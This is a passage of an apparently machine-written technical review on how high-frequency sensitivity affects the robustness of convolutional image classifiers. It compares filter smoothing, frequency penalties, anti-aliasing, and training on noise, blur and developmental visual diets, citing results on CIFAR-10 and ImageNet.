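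Adversarially trained networks often have smooth first-layer filters, in which neighbouring weights have similar values. Wang, Wu and colleagues noticed this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tried to get the same robustness by smoothing the first-layer filters of a network that had already finished training. They replaced each weight with

$$w'_{ij}=w_{ij}+\rho\sum_{(h,k)\in N(i,j)}w_{hk},$$

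where $N(i,j)$ contains the eight surrounding weights and $\rho$ sets the amount of smoothing. At the border of a filter, copies of the outermost weights stand in for the missing neighbours.

The formula strengthens the averaging filter $A$, which has nine equal weights, and weakens the high-frequency filter $B$, which has 8 in the middle and −1 around it. With $\rho=0.1$, $A$ becomes 80% stronger and $B$ 10% weaker. With $\rho=1$, $A$ becomes nine times as strong and $B$ vanishes.

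Smoothing with $\rho=1$ lowered accuracy on clean images from 85.6% to 63.1%. Under a multi-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 3% of its range, it raised accuracy from 0.3% to 8.6%, which is less than the 10% expected from guessing. Milder smoothing with $\rho=0.1$ lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.1 points and raised it under attack by only 0.6 points. In an adversarially trained network, smoothing with $\rho=1$ lowered accuracy under this attack from 40.3% to 33.7%, although it helped against perturbations three times as large.

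So robust networks can have smooth filters even if smooth filters alone don't make a network robust. Adversarial training adjusts all the layers together, so smooth filters may be a by-product or may help only when the later layers have adapted to them. Wang, Wu and colleagues didn't retrain the later layers after smoothing the filters, so those layers received some responses that were much too strong and lost others altogether. An attacker can also calculate a new perturbation for the smoothed network, using frequencies its filters still pass.

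Lukasik and colleagues tried the same smoothing on a ResNet-9 and could not reproduce the benefit. Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 87.6% on clean images, from 53.0% to 42.4% under a multi-step attack, and from 73.4% to 32.9% on corrupted images. The two results on attacks may be compatible, because Lukasik's attack could change each pixel by only 1/255 of its range. Without smoothing, the ResNet-9 still classified about half the images correctly under that attack, so its accuracy could fall much further than that of Wang's network, which was already near zero under a stronger attack.

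### A penalty on high frequencies

If mismatched later layers are the problem, the filters should change during training instead. Lukasik and colleagues did this by writing each filter as a weighted sum of the cosine patterns that they also used to measure filter frequencies. Training adjusts the coefficients of these patterns, and a penalty discourages large coefficients on the fine ones. For one layer, the penalty is

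$$R=m\,\|C_{\text{high}}\|+\max\!\big(\|C_{\text{next}}\|-\|C_{00}\|,\;0\big),$$

where each $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients over all filters in the layer.

The first term covers the finest patterns, which in a 3×3 filter are the five that contain the peak-and-trough sequence in at least one direction. The factor $m$ is about half the filter's width. The second term compares the flat pattern, $C_{00}$, with the next-lowest frequencies, which are the two gradients and their product. This second term is zero when the flat pattern is at least as strong as the other three together. Filter $A$ adds nothing to the penalty, and $B$ consists entirely of patterns in the first term.

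The network then minimises

$$L+\lambda\sum_{\text{layers}}R,$$

where $L$ is the usual loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. By default the sum covers only the first third of the layers, since adversarial training had shifted the filters towards low frequencies mainly in early layers. High-frequency filters remain possible, but they have to lower the loss by enough to justify their cost.

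On CIFAR-10, the penalty improved robustness in all three networks. These are average accuracies over five training runs, in per cent, before and after adding the penalty:

| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Under AutoAttack (1/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.3 → 90.5 | 68.0 → 74.1 | 10.8 → 29.1 |
| ResNet-9 | 94.3 → 93.1 | 73.4 → 77.7 | 37.5 → 44.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 90.4 → 89.2 | 68.1 → 71.9 | 45.5 → 53.5 |

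The attack is eight times weaker than the usual CIFAR-10 setting, so the last column shows resistance only to very small perturbations. Perturbations against the penalised networks moved towards lower frequencies, as expected when an attacker adapts to the network.

At the highest severity, ResNet-20's accuracy on pixelated images rose from 38% to 80%, which accounts for nearly a quarter of the total gain over 19 types of corruption. Accuracy rose from 38% to 54% with glass blur and from 24% to 32% with Gaussian noise, fell from 26% to 22% at low contrast, and hardly changed in fog. Most of these results fit the idea that the penalty makes a network less sensitive to fine detail. The exceptions are frost, a mainly low-frequency corruption, where accuracy rose from 51% to 70%, and impulse noise, a high-frequency one, where it fell from 32% to 25%.

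The gain on Gaussian noise also contrasts with the drop in *Frequency Regularization*, so pushing a network towards low frequencies can improve or reduce its robustness to noise, depending on the method.

The ImageNet results are mixed, and each comes from a single training run. EfficientNet-B0 kept its clean accuracy of 75.4%, and its error on ImageNet-C fell from 54.5% to 52.0%. ConvNeXt-Tiny, which has larger filters, lost two points of accuracy on clean images, and its ImageNet-C error rose from 41.9% to 44.3%. A little under half of that rise appeared when the researchers rewrote the filters as cosine patterns, before they added any penalty. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that networks with large filters may need different settings.

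The penalty made both networks rely more on shape. On images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the score for preferring shape rose from 23.5 to 29.4 for EfficientNet-B0 and from 24.8 to 32.3 for ConvNeXt-Tiny. ConvNeXt-Tiny also got better at recognising silhouettes (62.5% to 65.6%) but much worse at recognising images reduced to edges (48.1% to 38.8%). Edge images also show shape, but as thin lines, which the penalty makes harder to detect. ConvNeXt-Tiny's stronger preference for shape also came with more errors on corrupted images.

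### How downsampling creates false patterns

High frequencies can also cause problems through aliasing, which turns them into low frequencies. Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps several times, often by keeping only every second value in each direction. If a pattern varies too quickly for the remaining values to capture, it appears in the smaller map as a slower pattern that was not in the original map.

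Take a row of eight values containing a wave with three cycles:

$$1,\;-0.71,\;0,\;0.71,\;-1,\;0.71,\;0,\;-0.71.$$

Keeping every second value gives $1, 0, -1, 0$. Now take a wave with just one cycle:

$$1,\;0.71,\;0,\;-0.71,\;-1,\;-0.71,\;0,\;0.71.$$

Keeping every second value again gives $1, 0, -1, 0$, so later layers cannot tell which wave was in the original row. In general, a wave of $f$ cycles per value, with $f$ between $1/4$ and $1/2$, looks like a wave of $1/2-f$ after this step. A low-frequency filter in a later layer can therefore respond to high-frequency noise in the image, and smoothing that filter would not help.

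The remedy is to blur before downsampling. The three-value blur $\tfrac14(1,2,1)$ reduces the fast wave, and therefore the false pattern it creates, to 15% of its original strength, while the real, slow wave keeps 85%.

### Blurring only where the network downsamples

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added such a blur to several standard networks. Max-pooling, a common way to shrink a feature map, keeps the largest value in each small window. Pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting the row by one pixel changes the result to 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang split max-pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result, and put the blur between them. The output is then 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one, which are much closer to each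 other.

On ImageNet, a blur five values wide raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0% and lowered its mCE from 76.4 to 73.4. Accuracy improved from 31% to 36% with Gaussian noise, from 45% to 48% in fog and from 39% to 42% at low contrast. By contrast, the low-pass filter that Yin and colleagues placed in front of a ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy in fog by 17 points. Blurring inside the network, just before it would discard values anyway, evidently avoids that trade-off.

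Suppressing high frequencies helps with noise because averaging an $s\times s$ block of independent noisy values divides the noise variance by $s^2$, whereas picking one value from the block leaves the variance unchanged. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) reports the same quadratic relationship between noise energy and the downsampling factor when networks use anti-aliasing.

Zhang also found that a VGG network trained with the blur on CIFAR-10 learned smoother filters throughout, although the training did not penalise rough ones. Smooth filters can therefore be a side effect of a change that makes a network more robust, which is another reason not to treat them as the cause of robustness. The blur also does not make networks fully insensitive to shifts. The revised version of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports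 that shifting an atypical image by one pixel still had up to a 20% chance of changing an anti-aliased network's answer.

In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) varied where they put the blur in a ResNet-50 to find out whether the benefit comes from preventing aliasing or from removing fine detail in general. They reasoned that blurring should help most in the shortcut connections that downsample, because the 1×1 filters there can't learn to remove only the high frequencies.

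The results matched this reasoning. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.5% to 77.2% with a blur in those connections alone, and to 77.5% when the researchers also treated the other vulnerable layers. Blurring the first layer, whose 7×7 filters are large enough to learn a blur, slightly lowered accuracy. Blurring every layer lowered it to 74% or less, and to about 61% with the strongest blur. High frequencies inside the network are evidently useful as long as they don't turn into false low ones.

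Vasconcelos and colleagues also removed one sixteenth of the spectrum at a time from the test images. The anti-aliased network did better than the standard one whichever band was missing, so its advantage was not limited to images without fine detail. When both networks had the same data augmentation, anti-aliasing lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 67.4 to 65.5.

### Removing aliasing completely

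A small blur weakens aliasing but can't eliminate it. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) therefore downsamples in the Fourier domain. The layer takes the Fourier transform of a feature map, discards all frequencies above a quarter of a cycle per value, and transforms the rest back into a map with half the width and height. This removes every frequency that could cause aliasing without weakening the others.

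Removing aliasing entirely made little difference to a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.7% on clean images, but rose from 74.4% to 74.7% on corrupted images and from 7.2% to 10.0% under a weak multi-step attack. If aliasing were a main cause of this network's fragility, removing it should have helped more.

The effect was much larger with a form of adversarial training that saves computation by calculating each perturbation in a single step. This training often fails through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes robust to the single-step attack but not to stronger ones. The standard ResNet-18 scored 90.4% under the single-step attack and 0% under AutoAttack with perturbations of 8/255. With Fourier pooling, it scored 58.3% and 36.7%, respectively. Under AutoAttack, it scored only 3.8% with early stopping, a common remedy, and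 0.1% with Zhang's blur.

Grabinski and colleagues found that aliasing increased when catastrophic overfitting began during training. This fits the idea that aliasing contributes to the failure, but changing how the network downsamples can't be the only way to prevent it. Lukasik's penalty prevented catastrophic overfitting in a ResNet-9 without changing the downsampling, raising its AutoAttack accuracy from 0% to 40%.

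The benefits of anti-aliasing also depend on the network. When Lukasik and colleagues added Zhang's blur to a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 89.9% on clean images and from 68.0% to 66.7% on corrupted ones. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a blur of a given width removes a larger part of the object than on ImageNet.

### Matching responses to sharp and blurred images

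*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, from September 2025, describes a penalty on the network's responses instead of its weights. During training, each of the first three layers of a ResNet-18 applies the same filters to its input $x$ and to a low-pass copy $x'$. The loss includes 0.2 times the mean squared difference between the two sets of responses.

This is closely related to the cosine penalty. Convolution is linear, so the difference between the responses is just the filter's response to the detail that the blur removed. If $\hat K$ is the filter's gain and $G$ that of the blur, the penalty is proportional to

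$$\sum_f |\hat K(f)|^2\,\big(1-G(f)\big)^2\,|\hat x(f)|^2.$$

The last factor is the image's power, which in photographs falls with frequency $f$ as $1/f^2$. The blur removes almost nothing at the lowest frequencies, and photographs have little power for it to remove at the highest. For a first-layer filter, the penalty on each sinusoid is therefore heaviest at middle frequencies, whereas the cosine penalty targets the finest patterns regardless of the images.

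The method raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by only 0.3 points. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.8% on blurred images but fell from 51.5% to 49.6% on noisy ones, including a drop from 53.4% to 45.9% for impulse noise. According to the abstract, clean accuracy did not suffer, but in the results it fell from 84.8% to 84.2%. Repeated training runs would be needed to rule out chance as the cause of such small differences.

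The effect may be small because a network can reduce this penalty without changing its filters' preferred frequencies. For example, halving all the weights in a layer cuts the squared difference to a quarter. This would not change a standard ResNet-18's answers, because the network rescales each layer's responses in the next step. Lukasik's penalty can be reduced in the same way, but in that case the researchers checked the trained filters and found that they had shifted towards low frequencies.

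### The cost on clean images

The table compares changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The networks and attack strengths differ, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Method | Network and data | Clean | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing after training ($\rho=1$) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −22.5 | – | +8.3 |
| Cosine penalty | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.8 | +6.2 | +18.4 |
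| Fourier pooling | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Response matching | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.6 | +0.3 | – |
| Blur before downsampling | ResNet-50, ImageNet | +0.9 | +2.4 | – |

Smoothing reduces clean accuracy by far the most, probably because it is the only method that does not let the later layers adapt. The cosine penalty has the best trade-off between clean and corrupted accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training of the same ResNet-20 lowered accuracy on clean images by 17.6 points and left accuracy on corrupted images at 67.0%, slightly below that of the standard network. The blur is the only method in the table that improved clean accuracy, but it did so on ImageNet and lowered it on the small ResNet-20.

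### Do the filters' frequencies matter causally?

The best evidence that they do comes from a control experiment in which Lukasik and colleagues reversed the penalty, so that it discouraged mainly the flat pattern instead of the fine ones. These are the results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with the filters written as cosine patterns in every case:

| Penalty | Clean | Corrupted | Under AutoAttack (1/255) |
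|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 66.9 | 10.7 |
| High frequencies, first three layers | 90.4 | 70.9 | 22.8 |
| High frequencies, first third of layers | 89.9 | 74.0 | 26.8 |
| High frequencies, all layers | 88.8 | 74.0 | 26.2 |
| Low frequencies, first third of layers | 90.5 | 64.5 | 3.9 |

With the same images, labels and architecture, penalising high frequencies made the network more robust, while penalising low ones made it less so. If penalties helped in general, for example because any restriction on the weights prevents overfitting, both would have improved robustness. Choosing the best settings after the fact doesn't explain the gain either, because even the least effective high-frequency penalty in the table beat the standard network by 12 points under attack.

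Penalizing high frequencies in only the first three layers gave about three quarters of the gain in robustness to attacks. Extending the penalty beyond the first third of the network lowered accuracy on clean images without adding robustness. This fits the fact that early filters act on something close to the image itself, while a deep filter's frequency is a poor indicator of the image detail it uses.

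The filters' frequencies therefore affect robustness in this network, but the experiment doesn't show that they do in larger ones. Lukasik and colleagues ran the reversed penalty only on ResNet-20, and on ImageNet the ordinary penalty made one network more robust to corruptions and the other less robust. The anti-aliasing results are also evidence against a simple rule that fewer high frequencies are better, since a ResNet-50 became more accurate on both clean and corrupted images when high frequencies were removed only where it downsamples.

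## Does training on distorted images solve the problem?

Researchers can also keep the architecture unchanged and add distorted photographs to the training set. Networks trained this way often outperform people on the distortions they were trained on, but their performance on other distortions varies greatly with the kind of training.

### People and networks on the same distortions

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three ImageNet networks on twelve kinds of image change. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "truck". The short exposure limits feedback between brain areas, a kind of processing the networks lack.

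People and networks did about equally well on grey images and on images with false colours. People did better on all the other distortions, slightly at low contrast and by a large margin with noise, blur, high-pass filtering and rotation. The networks also spread their wrong answers less evenly over the categories than people did. With strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image "bottle".

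The researchers then trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on a different set of distortions. The table shows their accuracies in per cent, and random guessing would score 6.25%. Uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount, and phase noise randomly shifts the phase of each sinusoid in the image.

| Test images | People | Trained on clean images | Trained on uniform noise | Trained on salt-and-pepper noise | Trained on blur | Trained on all but uniform noise |
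|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, in colour | 88.5 | 96.7 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 86.1 | 95.5 |
| Uniform noise | 45.6 | 6.2 | 80.3 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | – | 6.1 | 6.2 | 79.4 | 6.2 | 78.6 |
| Blur | 49.8 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 10.4 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Low contrast | 47.6 | 13.1 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 39.8 | 90.9 |
| High-pass filtering | 48.5 | 18.9 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 74.7 |
| Phase noise | 57.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 46.6 | 82.9 |
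| Rotation by 90° | 78.5 | 36.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 40.4 | 80.1 |

The networks easily beat people on the distortion they had trained on. But the network trained on uniform noise did no better than guessing on salt-and-pepper noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Even training on every distortion in the table except uniform noise raised accuracy on uniform noise to only 11.0%. Leaving out salt-and-pepper noise instead gave 13.6% accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise.

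The network trained on uniform noise also failed on clean photographs. It had trained only on grey images with 30% of normal contrast, so sharp colour photographs were unlike its training images.

Training on blur transferred better. It tripled accuracy at low contrast and doubled it with phase noise, though it made the network worse on high-pass images. The noise results may make transfer look rarer than it is. The table tests each distortion at a single strength, and the noise was strong enough to reduce the standard network to guessing. A network that had become more robust only to milder noise would still score near 6%.

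### Training on noise

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, found more transfer between types of noise. They mixed a photograph $S$ with a noise pattern $N$ to make the test image

$$T=wS+(1-w)N,$$

where $w$ runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (a clean photograph). The threshold is the value of $w$ at which a person or network gets half the answers right, so a lower threshold means more robustness.

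The experiment used two kinds of noise. Gaussian noise is independent at every pixel. Phase-scrambled noise has the average spectrum of photographs but random phases, so it is mostly low-frequency and looks like clouds. Twenty people had average thresholds of 0.255 for Gaussian noise and 0.315 for cloudy noise. Eight standard networks had higher thresholds, 0.535 and 0.446 respectively, so they were less robust to both. Gaussian noise was also the harder kind for the networks, the reverse of the pattern in people. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the Gaussian noise but little of the cloudy noise, so one would expect this reversal if the networks made too little use of such averaging.

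Jang and colleagues took a VGG-19 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 16 categories. Training on noisy images alone made it better at recognizing noisy images but worse on clean ones. Mixing in clean images fixed this. The final network, trained on clean images and both kinds of noise, was more robust to either kind than any of the 20 people tested. Like people, it now did better with Gaussian noise than with the other kind.

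The noise-trained VGG-19 also resembled people in finer detail. In a second experiment, 20 people watched each of 800 objects emerge slowly from Gaussian noise and stopped the display when they recognised it. Their thresholds for individual images correlated at 0.24 with those of a standard VGG-19 and at 0.53 with those of the noise-trained one. The thresholds of two halves of the group correlated at 0.94, so the noise-trained network still left much of what makes an image hard for people unexplained. In functional MRI scans of eight people, the noise-trained network matched brain responses better than the standard one from the fourth layer onwards, and about equally well in the first three layers.

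Training on Gaussian noise did not help with phase-scrambled noise, or vice versa, but the training did transfer to some other distortions. Networks trained on Gaussian noise became more robust to salt-and-pepper noise. Those trained on phase-scrambled noise got better at high-pass images and worse at low-pass ones, as would be expected if they had learned to rely less on low frequencies.

The result for salt-and-pepper noise contradicts the 2018 result. Jang and colleagues say that the earlier study trained and tested its networks on the same photographs. That could inflate the scores on familiar distortions, but it wouldn't explain the failure on unfamiliar ones. A lack of clean training images doesn't explain it either. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network on half clean and half noisy images, and it scored 97.9% on clean images, 84.6% on uniform noise and 6.2% on salt-and-pepper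 noise.

The two remaining differences are that Jang's networks started from weights learned on clean ImageNet photographs, and that their noise was Gaussian instead of uniform. Neither study tested which of these matters. Yin and colleagues also found transfer on ImageNet, where training with Gaussian noise greatly improved accuracy on impulse noise, the benchmark's version of salt-and-pepper noise. The complete failure in 2018 therefore seems specific to that study's training set-up and the strength of its test noise.

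Jang and colleagues also collected 102 photographs of vehicles in bad weather and 102 in clear conditions. A version of VGG-19 trained with noise on all 1,000 ImageNet categories did as well as the standard network in clear conditions and significantly better in bad weather. This is encouraging because the distortions were real rather than computer-generated. But the test covered only eight types of vehicle and didn't separate fog from rain or snow. Both noise training and adversarial training had made networks less accurate in the benchmark's artificial fog.

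### Training on blur

Blur has a better claim than noise to be part of ordinary human experience. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and objects nearer or farther than the point of focus look blurred. Photographs in training sets are mostly sharp. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, therefore trained eight convolutional architectures, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, on three versions of ImageNet:

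- Standard training used only clear images.
- Weak-blur training used 69.4% clear images, 21.3% with a Gaussian blur of one pixel, and a few with up to five pixels. The proportions came from eye-tracking measurements of how blurred an object is just before people look at it.
- Strong-blur training used blurs of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels equally often. The strongest leaves less than half the amplitude above about 6 cycles per image.

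To see what had changed inside the networks, the researchers showed them gratings and measured which frequency each unit responded to most strongly. These frequencies were much lower in blur-trained networks than in standard ones, and strong blur lowered them further than weak blur did. Blur training also made most networks respond to a wider range of frequencies, especially in the middle layers.

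Networks trained on strong blur predicted the responses of macaque V1 and V2 cells better than standard networks did, even though the monkeys had seen only clear images. They did no better for two later areas, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex. Scans of ten people suggest why standard networks match the early areas less well. When images contained only high frequencies, people's early visual areas responded in much the same way to different objects, whereas standard networks told those objects apart very well. Blur-trained networks confused them more, as the brain did.

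Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 corruptions in the extended ImageNet-C. Training with strong blur helped with all the types of blur and noise, and with elastic stretching, JPEG compression and pixelation. It did not help with low contrast, brightness, fog, frost, snow, saturation or spatter. Zhang and colleagues class the first four of these as low-frequency corruptions. The pattern is close to what the two-filter calculation predicts for a network that has moved towards low frequencies.

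The gains on noise are the best evidence of transfer here, because the training images contained no noise. They seem to conflict with Geirhos's result, in which a blur-trained network scored 7.3% on uniform noise. But Jang and Tong tested five strengths of each corruption, including mild ones that could reveal a partial gain.

Training on blurred images gave little protection against adversarial attacks. Training with strong blur raised average accuracy from 13.6% to 19.6% under one weak attack and from 4.5% to 12.0% under another. Blur training also improved overall robustness in three vision transformers, so the benefit doesn't depend on convolutional filters.

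### The early-acuity hypothesis

Babies' vision is blurred at first and sharpens gradually. Children born blind from cataracts who have surgery later in childhood skip this blurred stage. They quickly gain fairly sharp vision but often have lasting difficulty recognising faces. Vogelsang and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed that the blurred stage is useful. Without fine detail, the visual system has to combine information over larger areas, and it may continue to do so once vision is sharp.

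Cataracts deprive these children of years of vision, including the blurred first stage, so their difficulties can't show which loss caused them. The National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018) describes a test of the idea on convolutional networks that learned to recognise faces. One network trained on blurred faces and then sharp ones, a second on the same images in the opposite order, and a third on sharp faces only.

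Blurred images enlarged the networks' receptive fields whenever they appeared in training, and the fields stayed large when sharp images followed. The network that began with blurred images performed best, the one that ended with them did poorly, and the one trained only on sharp images did worst. Since the first two used the same images, the order must have made the difference. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, a later paper on visual development, adds that the first-layer filters came to prefer lower frequencies and that the advantage was in recognising faces across different levels of blur. The experiment therefore supports a lasting benefit for blur, but it doesn't show that early blur protects against noise or fog.

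### Blurred images have to stay in the training set

The benefit did not carry over to a harder task. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021) trained MobileNet, a small convolutional network, on the thousand ImageNet categories in three ways. Full training used only unfiltered images. Gradual training began with images limited to about 6 cycles, then moved to 18, 30 and 48 cycles and finally to unfiltered images. Mixed training followed the same sequence but kept some of the blurrier images at each stage. In its last stage, half the images were unfiltered and an eighth came from each of the four filtered sets.

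| Highest frequency in test images | Full training (%) | Mixed training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cycles per image | 0 | 32 |
| 18 cycles per image | 21 | 48 |
| 30 cycles per image | 36 | 50 |
| 48 cycles per image | 48 | 51 |
| Unfiltered | 60 | 51 |

With gradual training, the network learned to recognise the blurriest images in the first stage, but its accuracy on them dropped to 0% as soon as it moved on to sharper ones. Jang and Tong had found the same in an earlier study, where networks trained on gradually sharper ImageNet photographs quickly lost the ability to recognise blurred objects.

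A result from Avberšek and colleagues may help reconcile this with the face experiment. They made hybrid images that combined the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. After gradual training, a middle layer still distinguished images by their coarse structure, but the final layer did not. Early blur may therefore have a lasting effect on the filters, as it did for faces, while later layers stop using coarse structure because fine detail predicts the label better. Face recognition may be less prone to this because faces share a coarse layout, although nobody has compared the two tasks in the same network.

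*Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr, 2023) favours early blur, as its title indicates, but for learning categories, which is different from coping with distorted images.

Mixed training lowered accuracy on unfiltered images by nine points. Much of that loss may have occurred because the network trained on unfiltered images only in the last stage. Yedla and Dubey kept the whole original training set and added filtered copies, and accuracy on unfiltered images fell by only 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points on Tiny ImageNet. Their method also raised accuracy on strongly blurred Tiny ImageNet images from 25.5% to 49.7%. However, the only distorted images they tested were filtered ones, so it is unclear whether the gain extends to other distortions.

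### Adding contrast and colour

An infant's vision is also weak in contrast and colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, combined all three limits in a training programme that takes a network from the vision of a newborn to that of a 25-year-old. The blur shrinks and colour increases with simulated age. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, the program removes every frequency whose power in the image is below

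$$T_t=\frac{\beta\,P_{\max}\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)},$$

where $t$ is the age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the power of the image's strongest frequency and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity as a fraction of its adult level. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the initial threshold and how quickly it falls.

Lu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on 16 types of distortion. At high severities, it was about twice as accurate as a network with standard training on noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on defects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. The version used in these tests lost 4.3 points of accuracy on clean images from ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, while another version with milder early limits gained 2 points.

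When the researchers trained networks with one limit at a time, the contrast limit helped most. Blur alone helped with blurred and JPEG-compressed images but did little against noise or weather. Jang and Tong found a broader benefit from blur, and a likely reason is that they kept the blur until the end of training, whereas in this study it faded. However, each of the networks with a single limit was trained only once.

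Lu and colleagues take the result as evidence that contrast matters more than the loss of fine detail. The two effects are hard to separate because the highest frequencies in photographs also have the least power. A threshold on power therefore removes mostly fine detail, though it keeps strong fine detail and removes faint coarse structure. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so the network trains on altered images for longer.

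A network trained on the simulated ages in shuffled order relied less on shape than one trained in chronological order. This comparison was about shape, so it doesn't show that the order matters for robustness to noise or blur.

Lu and colleagues also compared their programme with adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks did well against attacks similar to those in their training, but the developmental network was about twice as accurate under the strongest impulse noise and took less than a quarter of the computing time to train. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports gains in robustness from a related method that needs no labels. The method trains networks on videos of objects, and the videos become sharper and more colourful during training, as an infant's vision does. It also imitates infants' exposure to scenes that change smoothly over short periods.

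These programmes help with a somewhat wider range of distortions than blur training, which had not helped with weather. Methods that don't draw on human development can also do this, as AutoAugment did when it raised accuracy on both noise and fog on CIFAR-10.

### Do the filters have to change?

Blur training shifts a network's units towards lower frequencies, but noise training can work with little change to the first layer. Jang and colleagues compared VGG-19's weights before and after noise training and found that layers 2 to 17 had changed but the first layer hardly had. In the standard network, responses became more sensitive to Gaussian noise with each successive layer. After noise training, sensitivity fell from layer to layer instead, probably because later layers learned to pool responses over larger areas, which averages out the noise.

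Yedla and Dubey's experiment on Tiny ImageNet is a stricter test because they froze the first seven layers of a ResNet-101. Accuracy still nearly doubled on strongly blurred images and rose from 1.4% to 23.7% on the hardest high-pass images. Since the early filters did not change, they must already have passed on enough low- and high-frequency information for these gains, but the original later layers had not learned to use it.

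This limits how much of the fragility one can attribute to first-layer filters, at least for noise and filtering. But both networks started from weights learned on clean photographs, and a network trained on distorted images from the start might learn different filters and do better still. Repeating Jang and Tong's blur training with the early layers of a standard network frozen would show how much of the training's benefit depends on the shift to lower frequencies.

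## Does reliance on low frequencies cause robustness?

Lukasik and colleagues made a small network more robust by pushing its filters towards low frequencies, and less robust by pushing them towards high frequencies. Many methods that don't target frequency also make networks more robust and more reliant on low frequencies. This reliance might be why these methods work, or it might be a side effect.

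### Networks trained to match V1

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, looked for the cause of robustness in two networks trained on brain recordings as well as labels. One was a ResNet-18 trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and rewarded for representing two photographs similarly when mouse V1 responded to them similarly. The other was a VGG-19 trained both to classify greyscale Tiny ImageNet images and to predict how cells in monkey V1 had responded to photographs.

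Both networks were slightly less accurate than standard ones on clean images but more accurate on corrupted images, with the largest gains on noise. To measure adversarial robustness, Li and colleagues searched, for each image, for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer. They took the Fourier transform of these perturbations and found the half-power frequency, below which half of the power lies.

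| Measure | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, mouse V1 | VGG-19, standard | VGG-19, monkey V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful perturbation (units of 1/255 of the brightness range) | 1.34 | 3.09 | 1.93 | 2.64 |
| Half-power frequency (cycles per pixel) | 0.442 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.306 |
| Reversal frequency (fraction of the highest frequency) | 0.528 | 0.371 | 0.426 | 0.376 |

The last row comes from a test that involves no attack. The researchers combined the low frequencies of one photograph, $a$, with the high frequencies of another, $b$, from a different category:

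$$\hat I_{\text{hybrid}}=M\,\hat I_a+(1-M)\,\hat I_b,$$

where $M$ is 1 up to a chosen mixing frequency and 0 above it. When the mixing frequency is very low, nearly everything in the hybrid comes from $b$, and a well-trained network gives $b$'s label. As the mixing frequency rises, the network switches to $a$. The reversal frequency is the point at which both labels are equally likely, so a lower value means that less of the coarse structure is enough to decide the answer. On CIFAR-10 images, the standard ResNet-18 switched at about 8.4 cycles per image and the one trained with mouse data at 5.9.

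The mouse result fits the low-frequency explanation well. The monkey result fits less well, because the VGG-19 withstood perturbations 37% larger although the half-power frequency of those perturbations hardly changed. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the animals' eyesight. The mice saw images that covered about 67.5 degrees of visual angle, and mouse V1 cells prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree, or 2.7 cycles per image. The same calculation for the monkeys gives 16.3 cycles per image. The researchers suspect that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency. The comparison between the species is only suggestive, because the two networks also differed in architecture and training images.

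### Other robust networks and blurred input

Li and colleagues next compared six standard CIFAR-10 networks with nine that other researchers had made robust, seven to adversarial attacks and two to common corruptions. Perturbations against all nine had lower half-power frequencies than those against the standard networks. The lower this frequency was, the larger the perturbation had to be to fool the network.

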